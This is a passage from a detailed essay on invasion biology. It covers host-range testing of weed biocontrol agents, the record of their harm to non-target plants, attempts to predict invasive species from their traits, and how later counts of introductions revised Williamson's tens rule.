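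The managers could have found signs of trouble in Lake Tahoe, where the shrimp had also been introduced. A paper describing the decline of water fleas there appeared in 1975, the year of the last release upstream of Flathead. Like the Queensland entomologists who relied on results from Puerto Rico, the managers had generalised from one apparent success without knowing what had caused it.

### How host-range testing works

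In classical biological control of weeds, scientists import an insect, mite or fungus, called an agent, that attacks the weed in its native range. The main danger is that the agent will also attack other plants, so before releasing it they test which plants it can live on. This host-range testing developed over more than a century, and *How Safe Is Weed Biological Control?* (Hinz, Winston and Schwarzländer, 2019) describes its current form.

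The scientists begin with records of what the insect eats in its native range, and survey plants there if the records are poor. They then choose plants to test, starting with the weed's closest relatives and moving on to more distant ones. The reasoning is that a specialised insect recognises its host by certain traits, and closely related plants are more likely to share them. The list should also include crops and native plants, particularly rare native plants, from the region where they plan to release the insect.

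Scientists then run feeding and breeding trials. In no-choice tests, they give the insect only one kind of plant at a time and record whether it feeds, lays eggs and produces young that grow to adulthood. These tests show the full range of plants on which it can survive. In choice tests, they offer the insect the weed alongside other plants to see which it prefers.

Both kinds of test can mislead. An insect with no alternative may accept a plant that it would ignore in the wild, so Landcare Research's *New insights into predicting non target impacts* warns that no-choice tests can lead officials to reject safe agents. A choice test can make an unsafe agent look safe, because the insect may not have the same choice in the field. For example, a seed-feeding insect that becomes active before the weed has produced seeds may turn to another plant.

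Officials then weigh the risk to other plants against the damage the weed does, and decide whether to allow the release. For example, South African scientists wanted to use three leaf beetles from North and South America against invasive nightshades. All three completed their development on aubergines in the laboratory, but none had ever been a pest of aubergines in its native range, and the authorities allowed the release. One of the beetles now heavily damages its target weed, and the only recorded attack on aubergines was in one private patch.

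Until about 1960, scientists who released insects to control weeds either did no tests or checked only that the insect would not attack crops. From 1961 to 1990 they tested more of the weed's relatives, but usually species from the weed's native range. They did not routinely test native plants from the region where the insect would be released until about 1990.

### The record of harm to other plants

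Robert Pemberton, an American entomologist, published one of the first systematic counts of weed-control agents that attack native plants in 2000. He examined 117 agents introduced to Hawaii, the mainland United States and the Caribbean by 1994. Fifteen had begun to breed on native plants, all but one of them on relatives of the target weed. The exception was a lace bug released in Hawaii against the shrub lantana.

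Suckling and Sforza (2014), in *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?*, extended the count to 512 agents worldwide and graded the damage on a five-step scale. "Minimal" meant occasional feeding with little successful breeding, and "minor" meant damage from which the plants recovered. The three higher grades required an effect on a whole plant population, ranging from reduced reproduction to rapid decline. Of the 43 agents with a recorded effect, 33 were graded minimal and 6 minor.

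Hinz and colleagues reviewed 457 agents deliberately released by 2008 and found that 60 had attacked native or useful plants. The percentages in these reviews vary widely, mainly because each review counted something different.

| Review | Agents examined | What the reviewers counted | Agents responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pemberton | 117 | Breeding on native plants | 15 (12.8%) |
| Suckling and Sforza | 512 | Any recorded effect on other plants | 43 (8.4%) |
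| Suckling and Sforza | 512 | Harm to a plant population | 4 (0.8%) |
| Hinz and colleagues | 457 | Any attack in the field on native or useful plants | 60 (13.1%) |
| Hinz and colleagues | 457 | Attack that can persist without the target weed | 18 (3.9%) |
| Hinz and colleagues | 457 | Persistent attack that could reduce a plant population | 2 (0.4%) |

A low rate of harm could mean that the tests are accurate, or only that scientists chose harmless insects. The tests are better judged by whether scientists could foresee the attacks that did occur. Hinz and colleagues divided these attacks into 132 cases. In 70 of them (53 per cent), information available before the release gave reason to expect the attack. This standard is generous because it counts attacks that people could have predicted but did not. It also counts 21 cases in which the attack was more extensive than the evidence had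 suggested.

In 58 of the other 62 cases, nobody had tested the plant that the insect later attacked. In the remaining four, scientists had tested the plant and judged it safe. The errors therefore came mostly from the choice of plants to test, and rarely from the cage tests themselves. That choice has improved, with untested plants accounting for 54 per cent of cases from releases between 1961 and 1990 and 16 per cent from releases between 1991 and 2008.

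In two of the four mistakes, scientists had relied on choice tests alone. In the third, they released a moth from a different population than the one they had tested. In the fourth, pollen from the target weed blew onto sunflowers and stimulated a beetle to feed on them. None of the four did significant lasting harm. To calculate the tests' error rate, a reviewer would need to know how many plants the tests had cleared in total, not just that there were four mistakes in 1,517 releases.

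### The thistle weevil and the cactus moth

The most damaging agents were not among those four mistakes. The weevil *Rhinocyllus conicus*, which eats thistle seeds, was brought from Europe to North America in the late 1960s to control introduced thistles that were spreading over rangeland. Naturalists had found it on several genera of thistle in Europe, so there was good reason to expect it to attack American thistles. Before the release, researchers concentrated on crops. They tested only one native American thistle of the genus *Cirsium*, and only to see whether adult weevils would feed on it.

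The scientists involved knew that the weevil might use native thistles, but expected little harm because it preferred to lay eggs on the introduced thistles and its larvae developed more slowly on native ones. But it went on to breed on about a third of California's native *Cirsium* species. It has reduced local populations of Platte thistle, a sparse species of the Great Plains, and population models predict that it will hasten the decline of Pitcher's thistle, which is legally protected as a threatened species. The tests and field records had shown which plants were at risk, but not how badly the weevil would affect them.

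A related weevil, *Larinus planus*, is a more troubling case because Canadian scientists tested it on five native *Cirsium* species and concluded that it was unlikely to attack native thistles. Canada released it in 1990, and it has since attacked several native thistles, including Pitcher's thistle. The weevil probably reached the United States by accident, and people later spread it on purpose to control creeping thistle.

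The cactus moth, *Cactoblastis cactorum*, behaved as one would have predicted from its diet. After it succeeded against introduced prickly pear in Australia, people released it on Caribbean islands in 1957 to control native prickly pears they considered weeds. It then reached Florida, either on its own or with nursery plants from the Dominican Republic, and there it threatens several native cacti, including *Opuntia spinosissima*, one of the rarest plants in North America. Feeding tests could not have prevented this, because the moth's purpose was to eat prickly pears. The mistake was releasing it so close to a mainland with many more native species without allowing for its spread.

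Suckling and Sforza argue that regulators would not permit the thistle weevil or the cactus moth today, as do Hinz and colleagues. This seems right for the weevil, given how little its native hosts were tested. The argument is less reassuring about *Larinus planus*, which went through a testing programme much closer to modern practice.

### Why the narrower forecast does better

Weed-control scientists predict only whether an insect will feed and breed on a particular plant. They can observe this directly in a cage, usually within one generation. The promoters of the opossum shrimp needed to predict a chain of effects, from shrimp to water fleas to salmon, and they tested none of them.

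The animals also differ in how varied their diets are. A wolfsnail eats most kinds of snail and a Nile perch eats many kinds of fish, so their possible prey includes much of the local fauna. By contrast, many plant-eating insects can develop only on a few related plants. In the cases that Hinz and colleagues collected, 76 per cent of attacks were on plants of the same family as the weed, so scientists can look for plants at risk mainly among the weed's relatives. Most of the other attacks were brief outbreaks, in which insects that had run out of weeds nibbled on whatever grew nearby, or came from early releases of insects with broad diets.

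The effect of the tests is hard to separate from the effect of choosing specialised animals. The trend over time is some evidence that the tests helped. The share of releases that led to an attack on other plants fell from 14.8 per cent before 1961 to 5.3 per cent in 1991–2008, and the share of agents that could persist on other plants fell from 12 per cent to 1 per cent. But stricter regulations could have caused part of the fall, and recent releases have had less time to do harm, which can be slow to appear, as with Nile perch, which would have looked harmless for two decades.

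Caution can also block useful releases. *Successes We May Not Have Had*, by Hinz, Schwarzländer and colleagues, compared test results with later field data for five insects that had successfully controlled weeds in the United States. The tests had generally either predicted the risk to other plants correctly or overestimated it. The researchers concluded that regulators would probably not approve any of the five today.

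Louda, Pemberton and colleagues concluded in *Nontarget Effects—The Achilles' Heel of Biological Control?* that host-range tests show which plants an insect can use, but not how heavily it will use them in the field. Predicting that requires information on plant and insect populations.

Indirect effects are even harder to predict. Bitou bush, a South African shrub that has overrun much of the coast of New South Wales, cannot set seed without pollen from another plant. In 1996, scientists released a fly whose larvae eat the shrub's seeds. Gross, Whitehead and colleagues filmed the flowers for 150 hours and found that the fly had become the shrub's most common pollinator, making 52 per cent of pollinator visits (*Unsuccessful introduced biocontrol agents can act as pollinators of invasive weeds*, 2017). The fly may still destroy more seeds than it helps to create, but testing which plants it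 eats could not have shown that it would pollinate the weed.

Scientists are also less successful at predicting whether an agent will work. EPPO, the plant protection organisation for Europe and the Mediterranean, summarises a review of 468 agents released in 90 countries up to 2012. Reviewers could grade the impact of 313 of them, and 55 per cent of those did medium, variable or heavy damage to the target weed. Safety tests show only what the insect can eat. To control a weed, the insect must also survive in a new climate, multiply and do enough damage to reduce the weed's population.

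### Harm that nobody recorded

These reviews can count only the attacks that somebody noticed. Systematic surveys after a release are rare, and many records come from chance observations. New Zealand's surveys have probably been the most thorough. Of 50 agents released there by 2008, eight (16 per cent) are recorded as attacking other plants. But scientists had systematically surveyed only 33 of the 50, and the rate based on those 33 is 24 per cent. If the same correction applied worldwide, the figure of 13 per cent would rise to about 20, and countries with fewer surveys might need a larger correction.

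Serious harm is less likely to have escaped notice. Suckling and Sforza argue that people would probably have detected the decline of a whole plant population, and Hinz and colleagues make the same argument for rare species in the countries most active in weed control. The argument is reasonable for a conspicuous thistle in Nebraska but weaker for an obscure plant on an island that botanists seldom visit. Low rates of recorded attack in parts of Africa and Oceania may partly reflect a lack of monitoring. Many of the reviewers work in biological control and have an interest in its reputation.

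Even so, only extreme under-recording would overturn the main result. If one in ten of the 512 agents that Suckling and Sforza examined had harmed a plant population, there would be about 51 harmful agents, and reviewers would have had to miss more than 45 of them. The claim that fewer than 1 per cent do such harm is much less secure, because a handful of undiscovered cases would refute it.

### Famous failures as a selected sample

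People remember the wolfsnail, the Nile perch and the cane toad because of the damage they did, so counting such cases cannot show how often introductions cause harm. The wolfsnail was one of 17 predatory snails released in Hawaii, and most of the others are known only to specialists. Among weed-control agents, one species, the thistle weevil, once accounted for about half of all recorded effects on non-target plants.

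Spencer and colleagues give a fuller list for Flathead Lake and its rivers, with 17 introduced fish species. By 1991, two had disappeared, nine had a limited range, four had a moderate one and only two had spread extensively. These figures measure spread rather than harm, but a historian who knew only about the shrimp would be misled about what usually followed an introduction there.

Selection bias does not explain every failure. Opossum shrimp also produced few lasting benefits for fish in many other lakes where managers stocked them, so Flathead Lake was typical in that respect. A single case can also establish that a mechanism is real, regardless of how often it occurs.

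The weed-control record is also a selected sample, but in the opposite direction, because scientists look for insects with narrow diets and officials reject many of those that seem risky. The low rate of harm among the insects that are released is therefore weak evidence about the plants and animals that people import for gardens, farms and aquariums, since nobody chose those for being unable to spread.

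## The search for traits that mark an invader, from 1958

Border officials cannot run cage trials on every shrub and aquarium fish proposed for import. Ecologists hoped to find traits that invaders share, so that an official could look up a species' seeds, size or lifespan and decide without testing it.

### Elton, Baker and the ideal weed

Charles Elton, a British ecologist, brought the study of biological invasions together in *The Ecology of Invasions by Animals and Plants* (1958). He paid close attention to the places that invaders enter, noting that most invasions occur on farmland or other land that people have altered, and he gave islands their own chapter. Later data offer some support for his attention to islands. Cohen's *Success factors in the establishment of human-dispersed organisms* presents data in which insects and other arthropods released to control pests established in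 40 per cent of cases on islands and 30 per cent on continents.

In 1964, the botanist Herbert Baker helped organise a symposium on the genetics of colonising species. He compared pairs of closely related plants in which only one had spread widely. In an appendix to his talk, published in 1965, he listed the traits of an "ideal weed". Such a plant would germinate in many conditions, flower soon after sprouting, fertilise itself if necessary, and scatter many seeds near and far. Ecologists have often cited the list, but the paired comparisons were arguably more useful because they included plants that had failed to spread.

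In the 1980s, the Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment (SCOPE), part of an international council of scientific unions, ran a large research programme on invasions. Researchers asked what makes a species a successful invader and what makes a site easy to invade.

### Traits that contradicted one another

The programme and the wider literature produced a long list of proposed traits, many of them incompatible. Cohen found that researchers disagreed about whether invaders typically have short or long lives, small or large bodies and, among plants, small or large seeds. Enserink's 1999 report in *Science*, *Biological Invaders Sweep In*, described three studies that disagreed even though all of them covered Britain's invasive plants. One found that large seeds favoured invasion, another that small seeds did, and the third that seed size made no difference.

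Some of these findings may be compatible, because a trait can help a species at one stage of an invasion and hinder it at another. The British ecologist Michael Crawley found that insects released to control weeds were more likely to establish if they lived long and scattered their eggs, but those with short lives and clustered eggs tended to control the weed better.

Other findings came from poor comparisons. Many researchers looked for traits that were common among successful invaders without checking how common they were among species that failed. Small seeds don't help predict invasion if 90 per cent of both invasive and failed plants have them. People seldom record failures, except for deliberate releases such as biological-control insects, birds and game fish. Some researchers used a region's native species in place of the failures, which Cohen considers suspect because nobody has shown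 that natives resemble the species people released.

Related species can also distort the results, because they share many traits and so are not independent evidence. In a study of birds introduced to New Zealand, small birds at first appeared to establish more often than large ones. The pattern reversed once the researcher accounted for how closely the birds were related.

In 2001, Cynthia Kolar and David Lodge, of the University of Notre Dame, reviewed research published between 1986 and 1999, looking for studies that covered at least 20 species and used statistics to compare successes with failures. They found one on transport and 14 on establishment or spread.

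### The argument that prediction was futile

Cohen credits the ecologists Daniel Simberloff and Mark Williamson with suggesting that the search for broad predictive traits might be futile. Speaking about the SCOPE programme, Williamson told Enserink, "We just didn't find anything." This pessimism may have discouraged people from trying. In 1998, Ricciardi and Rasmussen wrote that freshwater biologists had made few attempts to predict invaders, apparently because they thought such efforts were costly and futile.

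The pessimists also had evidence that the timing of invasions was hard to predict. Biologists had predicted since the 1920s that the zebra mussel, a small Eurasian shellfish, would reach the Great Lakes in ships' ballast water. It was absent for so long that by 1988, according to the invasion biologist James Carlton, it would have been reasonable to study why it could not live in America. It invaded at about that time. Three fig species grew harmlessly in Florida gardens for about a century, then began to spread after the wasps that pollinate them arrived. Brazilian pepper, also a garden plant in Florida, spread suddenly around 1950, and nobody knows why.

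The mussel invasion is weaker evidence against prediction than the fig trees are. Biologists named the right mussel and the right route, and were wrong only about the date. With the fig trees, no examination of the trees would have revealed when a particular wasp would arrive.

Simberloff and Williamson mainly doubted that ecologists would find traits that identify invaders among all kinds of organisms and in all kinds of places. Their argument did not settle whether a rule could work for a single group of organisms.

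### A rule for pines

Foresters have planted about 100 species of pine in South Africa, some of them since 1680, and only a handful have spread into the native shrubland. In 1996, Marcel Rejmánek and David Richardson compared 12 invasive pines with 12 that were not invasive. Three traits separated the two groups well. Invasive pines had small seeds, began to reproduce young, and had short intervals between large seed crops. These traits could plausibly help a pine invade, since light seeds travel far on the wind and a tree that reproduces early and often can spread quickly.

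Rejmánek and Richardson combined the traits in a discriminant function, which is a weighted sum. The researcher chooses the weights that best separate the scores of the two known groups, then classifies a new species by whether its score is above or below a cut-off. They later extended the idea to other conifers. In *Invasiveness of Conifers*, they associate invasion with seeds lighter than 30 milligrams, and very often with a juvenile period under 15 years and less than 5 years between large seed crops. The stone pine and the yew are exceptions, because animals carry their seeds.

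According to Enserink, the pine function also correctly classified 38 of 40 woody plants known to be invasive, a sensitivity of 95 per cent. This figure does not measure specificity, since a rule that flagged every woody plant as invasive would have scored 40 out of 40.

A later test was less favourable. *What determines pine naturalization* (2012) examined which pines people had introduced to New Zealand and Great Britain, and which of those had established. The best predictors of establishment were human factors, such as use in forestry, and a close match in climate. The pine function and its component traits were much weaker predictors. However, Rejmánek and Richardson had designed their rule for a slightly different test, comparing pines that spread with pines that did not. Wyse and Hulme (2021), in *Dispersal potential rather than risk assessment scores predict the spread rate*, found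 that a pine's capacity to disperse its seeds predicted how fast it spread across New Zealand. Seed traits may therefore matter more once a population has established.

Researchers also found patterns in broader groups of plants. *Predicting Invasions of Woody Plants Introduced into North America* (1997) used discriminant functions to separate woody plants that had invaded the continent from those that had not. The functions classified 86.2 per cent of species correctly in cross-validation, which tests a model on species not used to fit it. The predictors included the plants' biology, where they came from and where they had spread.

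### A model for fish in the Great Lakes

Kolar and Lodge thought that earlier researchers had failed because they mixed different organisms, places and stages of invasion. Their 2002 study covered only fishes introduced to the North American Great Lakes and analysed each stage separately. They compared 24 species that had become established with 21 that had not, using 13 features of the fishes' life history, 5 habitat needs, 6 aspects of invasion history, and whether people used the fish.

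They tested each discriminant function with a method called the jackknife. They left out one fish, fitted the function to the others, checked whether it classified the omitted fish correctly, and repeated this for every fish.

| Outcome predicted | Traits associated with it | Correct on the fish used for fitting | Correct in the jackknife test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Establishment | Faster growth, tolerance of a wide range of temperature and salinity, a history of invasion | 87% | 83% |
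| Fast spread | Slower growth, poor survival in warm water, tolerance of a wide range of temperature | 94% | 90% |
| Nuisance to people | Smaller eggs, tolerance of a wide range of salinity, survival in colder water | 89% | 80% |

They also built a decision tree, which sorts species through a series of yes-or-no questions. It classified 94 per cent of the fishes correctly for establishment, but only 82 per cent in cross-validation. Accuracy normally falls in cross-validation because a model partly fits chance patterns in the data used to build it. The models still added information, since always guessing "established" would have been right for 24 of the 45 species, or 53 per cent.

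Fast growth helped fish establish, but the fish that spread quickly grew more slowly. A researcher who had pooled establishment and spread could have found no effect of growth.

Only the 24 established species could be used to build the models of spread and nuisance, so one misclassified species would change the measured accuracy by about four percentage points. The jackknife also reuses the same lakes and history of introductions, so it cannot show whether a model would work for fish that arrive by a new route.

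Kolar and Lodge then applied the models to 66 fishes from the Black and Caspian sea region. Both methods predicted that 22 of them would establish if introduced, and the later models picked out five of these as fast-spreading nuisances, including the European perch and the monkey goby.

They were more cautious about two Asian carp. The models predicted that silver carp would spread slowly in the lakes and not be a nuisance, although it had already spread fast through the upper Mississippi and Illinois rivers, where it leaps out of the water and injures boaters. None of the fishes used to build the models behaved like that, and a model fitted to past invaders can be least reliable for the species that differ most from them. The models also predicted that black carp would fail to establish, but it feeds mainly on molluscs, which are abundant in the lakes.

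### Reviews of many traits

In *Propagule pressure* (2006), Colautti, Grigorovich and MacIsaac scanned about 1,000 abstracts for traits linked to invasiveness across organisms and places. They found 79 relevant studies, with 91 comparisons between groups of species, and recorded whether each of 13 traits helped invasion, hindered it or made no difference.

Only 3 of the 13 traits had consistent effects when all stages of invasion were combined. Successful invaders tended to germinate better, produce more offspring, and use habitats similar to those of the species they were compared with. Body size was typical of the other ten traits, with a positive effect in eight comparisons, a negative effect in six and no effect in three.

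The scale of releases, or propagule pressure, was a far better predictor. It had a positive effect in 55 of 64 comparisons and a negative effect in none, counting studies of which habitats are easy to invade. A history of invasion or a wide distribution elsewhere had a positive effect in all six comparisons that covered it, but six were too few for a formal test.

Colautti and colleagues used a crude method. They counted only results reported in abstracts, where researchers tend to leave out traits that made no difference. They also pooled plants with animals, which could hide a trait that matters in only one group. Their result is evidence against traits that mark invaders of every kind, but a rule could still predict well which pines will invade.

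Keith Hayes and Simon Barry reached a similar conclusion in 2008 with a different method. They reviewed 49 studies that tested 115 characteristics in seven groups of organisms. Three predictors of establishment had support from at least four independent data sets and no contrary evidence: a climate or habitat match, success as an invader elsewhere, and the number of individuals released. Several reproductive traits were associated with invasion in plants, but none held in any other group.

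Evidence about spread was weaker. Across different groups, only climate match was consistently associated with how large an area a species came to occupy, and no single group had two independent data sets supporting that association.

### How human choices create false traits

Colautti and colleagues explain that, because people do not import species at random, a trait that has no effect on invasion can look like a cause of it. Suppose that gardeners import 80 plant species with large flowers and 20 with small ones, and that 15 per cent of each group establish. Of the 15 established species, 12 will have large flowers. If half of the native species have small flowers, a researcher who compares the established species with the natives will conclude that large flowers help plants to invade. A comparison with the 85 species that failed to establish would show that flower size made no difference.

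Something like this seems to have happened with flowering rush, a European water plant, around the Great Lakes. The widespread form has larger flowers than the rarer one but produces very few viable seeds. Its success probably reflects how often people planted it.

A screening rule built on such a pattern could flag harmless plants that resemble popular imports and clear dangerous ones that nobody has wanted to import until now. It could also change the outcome it was meant to predict. If an official classifies a species as harmless, traders may import more of it, and the extra releases make an invasion more likely.

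### Why circumstances predict better than biology

Small releases often fail by chance, whatever the species' traits. The US National Research Council's *Predicting Invasions of Nonindigenous Plants and Plant Pests* (2002) adds that sparse populations may fail because individuals cannot find mates. Simulations suggest that one large release works best where conditions are steady and mates are hard to find, while many small releases work better where conditions vary a lot.

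Using sales records from a Florida nursery, Robert Pemberton found that plants sold for only one year had a 1.9 per cent chance of establishing in the wild, compared with 68.8 per cent for those sold for more than three decades. Some of this difference may arise because nurseries keep selling plants that grow well locally. But Colautti and colleagues point out that researchers who chose how many biological control insects to release in experiments also consistently found that larger releases helped the insects establish.

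Climate match works more simply, because a species that cannot survive the winter will fail regardless of its seeds or growth rate. But a good match does not guarantee success. *Pine invasions* examined 12 widely planted pines known to be highly invasive and found that climate predicted where they succeeded, but another factor explained where they failed. *A trait-centered approach to risk assessment of non-native fishes in trade*, a later study of fish sold as pets and bait, suggests a similar limit. It links climate match to establishment, but found that a fish's position in the food chain best predicted its ecological impact, with predators near the top doing the most harm.

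Invasion history is useful because it reflects the combined effect of all a species' traits, including those nobody has measured. A plant that has invaded Chile has survived transport, reproduced in a new climate and coped with unfamiliar enemies. An official can expect that it might do the same in Australia without knowing how it did so.

A species' invasion history can still be misleading. A popular species has had more chances to invade, so a bad record may partly reflect how widely people planted it. A clean record may mean either that people took a species to 50 countries and it invaded none of them, or that nobody has ever taken it outside its native range.

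### Species that nobody has moved before

For a species that has never left its native range, there is no invasion history to consult, and such species are common among newcomers.

*How robust is the Australian Weed Risk Assessment protocol?* (2012) applied Australia's scoring system for plant imports to 115 pine species in New Zealand and Britain. The scores distinguished the pines that had established from those that had not, but only when the scorers knew how each species had behaved elsewhere. Without that knowledge, the system might not distinguish between closely related species. Even with it, the scores did not predict how far the pines would spread.

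An assessor can instead look at how a species behaves in its native range. John Scott and Dane Panetta found in 1993 that southern African plants that became weeds in Australia had already been weeds in southern Africa. But native enemies and competitors may keep a species in check, and it leaves many of them behind when people move it. Its behaviour may also change, as the cane toad's did in northern Australia.

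## The tens rule and the counts that revised it, 1986 to 2024

When little is known about a species, an assessor can still consider how often species of its kind become invasive. The best-known estimate is the tens rule, which says that a species has about a one in ten chance of passing each step towards becoming a pest. Mark Williamson, who doubted that ecologists would find traits common to all kinds of invaders, helped to develop it. Ecologists have since counted many more introductions, and most of their counts give rates higher than one in ten.

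### From two steps to three

In 1986, Williamson and K. C. Brown analysed records of species that people had brought to Britain and suggested that about a tenth had become established, and that about a tenth of those had become pests. By 1993, Williamson was calling this the 10:10 rule. He thought it fitted British plant data adequately, and he predicted from it that invaders should be rarer than native species. British ducks, geese and swans showed this pattern.

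Williamson studied past invasions partly to judge the risk from genetically modified organisms, which scientists were starting to release. He expected most modified organisms to have little ecological effect and a few to do serious damage, which in his view justified field trials and monitoring.

In 1996, Williamson and Alastair Fitter published the version that ecologists usually cite, which has three steps:

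1. Escape: about 10 per cent of the species that people import reach the wild.
2. Establishment: about 10 per cent of those form self-sustaining populations.
3. Becoming a pest: about 10 per cent of established species do economic harm.

Williamson and Fitter called a species "introduced" only if it had reached the wild, so a plant that had never left a greenhouse was "imported."

Williamson took "about 10 per cent" to mean anything from 5 to 20 per cent. Multiplying the steps together quickly widens that range, which looks fairly narrow for a single step.

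| | 5% at each step | 10% at each step | 20% at each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imported | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Living wild | 50 | 100 | 200 |
| Established | 2.5 | 10 | 40 |
| Pests | 0.125 | 1 | 8 |

A country with one pest per 8,000 imports and a country with 64 would both fit the rule, so a test of a single step is much stricter than a test of the whole sequence.

### The exceptions

The people who proposed the rule knew that some groups succeeded much more often than one time in ten. Suckling and Sforza recount that the proposers made an exception for agents released to control weeds, which had a 61 per cent chance of establishment and a 32 per cent chance of successful control. They put this down partly to the large numbers that scientists release. Birds in Hawaii and food crops in Britain were other exceptions.

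These exceptions cover a large part of what people introduce, because many introductions are deliberate. *Alien Plants Introduced by Different Pathways Differ in Invasion Success* compares plants in the Czech Republic by how they arrived. Of the species released deliberately, 45 per cent established and 20 per cent became invasive. For plants that escaped from cultivation, the figures were 26 and 8 per cent. For contaminants of other goods, they were 17 and 5 per cent, and the figures for stowaways were similar.

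Only accidental arrivals established at a rate within Williamson's range. Even among these, more than a quarter of the established species became invasive.

Suckling and Sforza also suggested that the rule might describe the agents' harm to other plants, since about a tenth of agents affected those plants at all and about a hundredth harmed a plant population. The match is probably a coincidence, because scientists choose the agents for their narrow diets.

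### Counts of vertebrates

Jeschke and Strayer (2005), in *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America*, examined every freshwater fish, mammal and bird native to either continent. People had introduced only about 5 per cent of each continent's native species to the other. About half of the introduced species established, and about half of the established ones spread.

An introduced vertebrate had about a one in four chance of becoming invasive, meaning that it spread, whereas the tens rule implies one in a hundred. The 5 per cent figure does not test the escape step, because most of the other 95 per cent were probably never imported. Success rates were similar in both directions, which is evidence against an old belief that Eurasian species are exceptionally good invaders.

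A worldwide count by Jeschke (2008), *Across islands and continents, mammals are more successful invaders than birds*, found that 79 per cent of introduced mammals and 50 per cent of introduced birds had established. Of the established species, 63 per cent of mammals and 34 per cent of birds had become invasive. Multiplying these averages suggests that about half of introduced mammals and about a sixth of introduced birds became invasive.

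Jeschke had no worldwide data on how many individuals people had released, so it is unclear whether mammals are better invaders than birds or whether people tried harder to establish them.

Amphibians and reptiles also exceeded the rule. Ferreira, Callahan and colleagues (2012), in *Global assessment of establishment success for amphibian and reptile invaders*, collected these records of species introduced to particular places:

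| | Species | Places | Successes | Failures | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amphibians | 161 | 55 | 206 | 165 | 67% |
| Reptiles | 469 | 116 | 560 | 641 | 62% |

Dividing total successes by total records gives lower establishment rates than the published averages, 56 per cent for amphibians and 47 per cent for reptiles. The published averages probably give a place with few records as much weight as a place with many. Both methods give establishment rates far above 20 per cent.

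### Reviews of the tests

In *Support for major hypotheses in invasion biology is uneven and declining*, Jeschke, Gómez Aparicio and colleagues (2012) found 74 tests of the tens rule. They counted a test as supporting the rule if the success rate was between 5 and 20 per cent, as questioning it if the rate was above 25 per cent, and as undecided if the rate was below 5 per cent or between 20 and 25 per cent.

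Only 28 per cent of the tests supported the rule, which placed it fifth among the six hypotheses the team reviewed. Plants and invertebrates fitted it better than vertebrates, but no more than half of the tests supported it in any group. Support was about ten percentage points lower in more recent studies than in early ones.

Some of the tests that failed to support the rule found rates below 5 per cent, so not all of them are evidence that the rule's rate is too low. A vote count also gives a study of ten species as much weight as a study of a thousand. Only seven of the 74 tests concerned escape, the rule's first step, presumably because few people keep lists of imports that stay in captivity or cultivation. Of the rest, 50 concerned establishment and 17 concerned spread or pest status.

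In *Tens rule*, Jeschke and Pyšek (2018) combined the actual rates from 102 tests in 65 publications. They separated two claims that ecologists had often treated as one. The "invasion tens rule" holds that about 10 per cent of species pass each successive step. The "impact tens rule" holds that about 10 per cent of established species, and 1 per cent of all introduced ones, do significant harm.

They found no support for the tens rule. On average, about 25 per cent of plants and invertebrates and 50 per cent of vertebrates passed each step, and they proposed using these rates instead. The change is large when it applies to two steps in a row. Of 1,000 species that reach the wild, each rule predicts the following:

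| Rate at each step | Established | Invasive |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (tens rule) | 100 | 10 |
| 25% (plants and invertebrates) | 250 | about 63 |
| 50% (vertebrates) | 500 | 250 |

Like the 10 per cent they replace, these figures are averages over very different cases. Jeschke's own figures for the step from established to invasive are 34 per cent for birds and 63 per cent for mammals, well below and well above 50 per cent.

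### A larger count of plants

The original evidence for the rule came partly from small groups of plants in Britain and Australia. In *Quantifying vulnerability to plant invasion across global ecosystems*, Pfadenhauer and Bradley (2024) assembled a database of 9,501 established plants and 2,924 invasive ones from hundreds of places. They defined the invasion rate as the share of established species with negative impacts, so they tested only the last step of the rule.

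The share of established plants counted as invasive averaged 17 per cent for countries and 25 per cent for continents. At least part of this difference arises because a plant that is invasive in only some countries still counts as invasive for the whole continent. For example, a plant that has established in ten countries and does harm in two is invasive on a fifth of the national lists on which it appears, but it is also invasive on the continent's list. A continental rate is therefore a poor guide to what an established plant will do in one country.

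Among places with at least 2,000 recorded non-native plants, rates ranged from 7.2 to 33.8 per cent. They were higher on islands than on mainlands, and higher in the tropics than elsewhere. The tropical result was unexpected because many ecologists had thought that ecosystems with many native species resist invasion.

In *Human activity drives establishment, but not invasion, of non-native plants on islands*, Pfadenhauer, DiRenzo and Bradley (2024) looked for the reasons behind such differences on islands. They concluded that human land use probably reflects how many plants people bring in, and that this matters more for establishment than for later invasion. Warm climates and varied habitats create opportunities for both. If the causes differ from step to step, there is no obvious reason to expect the same success rate at each.

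*Revisiting the "Tens Rule"* (2024), from NE CASC, a climate adaptation research centre in the north-eastern United States, suggests a "twenties rule" worldwide. But the average rate in the north-eastern states and neighbouring Canadian provinces was only 11.1 per cent, so the tens rule works well there, as it did for the British plants that Williamson studied.

### How much of the difference comes from definitions

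Worldwide counts of documented harm are closer to the tens rule than the counts of spread are. IPBES's *Messages from the summary for policymakers*, a factsheet from its 2023 assessment, gives the number of species in each group that have established, spread and done harm:

| Group | Invasive species | Share of established species |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | 1,061 | 6% |
| Invertebrates | 1,852 | 22% |
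| Vertebrates | 461 | 14% |
| Microbes | 141 | 11% |

Three of the four shares lie within Williamson's range of 5 to 20 per cent, and the fourth, for invertebrates, is just above it. Vertebrates depart furthest from the rule when researchers count spread, but they fit it when IPBES counts harm. Many introduced birds and mammals spread without documented damage.

The IPBES figures are probably too low, as IPBES acknowledges, because many species remain unstudied. The undercount could be large for plants. Nearly a quarter of the more than 12,000 plant species in Pfadenhauer and Bradley's database are invasive, compared with 6 per cent of the established plants IPBES counted. IPBES counted somewhat more established plants, but most of the gap arises because it counted 1,061 invasive ones, while Pfadenhauer and Bradley counted 2,924. The two teams must have applied different standards of harm.

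National records are more detailed, and Britain's still roughly fit the original rule. An earlier edition of the official British indicator listed 194 harmful species out of 2,016 established ones. The 2025 edition, *Pressure from invasive species*, by the British government's nature conservation adviser, JNCC, lists 200 out of 2,074. The share is 9.6 per cent in both editions.

But JNCC staff first drew up the list in 2014 from species with an actual or potential negative effect on ecosystems, whereas Williamson and Fitter defined pests as species that did economic damage. The list also includes some species that are still rare. Only 108 have established across at least a tenth of Britain's land or coast, and counting only those lowers the invasive share to about 5 per cent.

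### Failed introductions that nobody recorded

The high rates of establishment may be overstated, because nearly every count is likely to miss some failed introductions. If *I* species reach the wild and a share *S* of them establish, the number of established species is *E* = *I* × *S*. Ecologists can estimate *E* from the species living in a place now. They seldom know *I*, because a few escaped parrots that die in their first winter leave no record. When such failures are missing, *I* is too small and the calculated *S* is too large.

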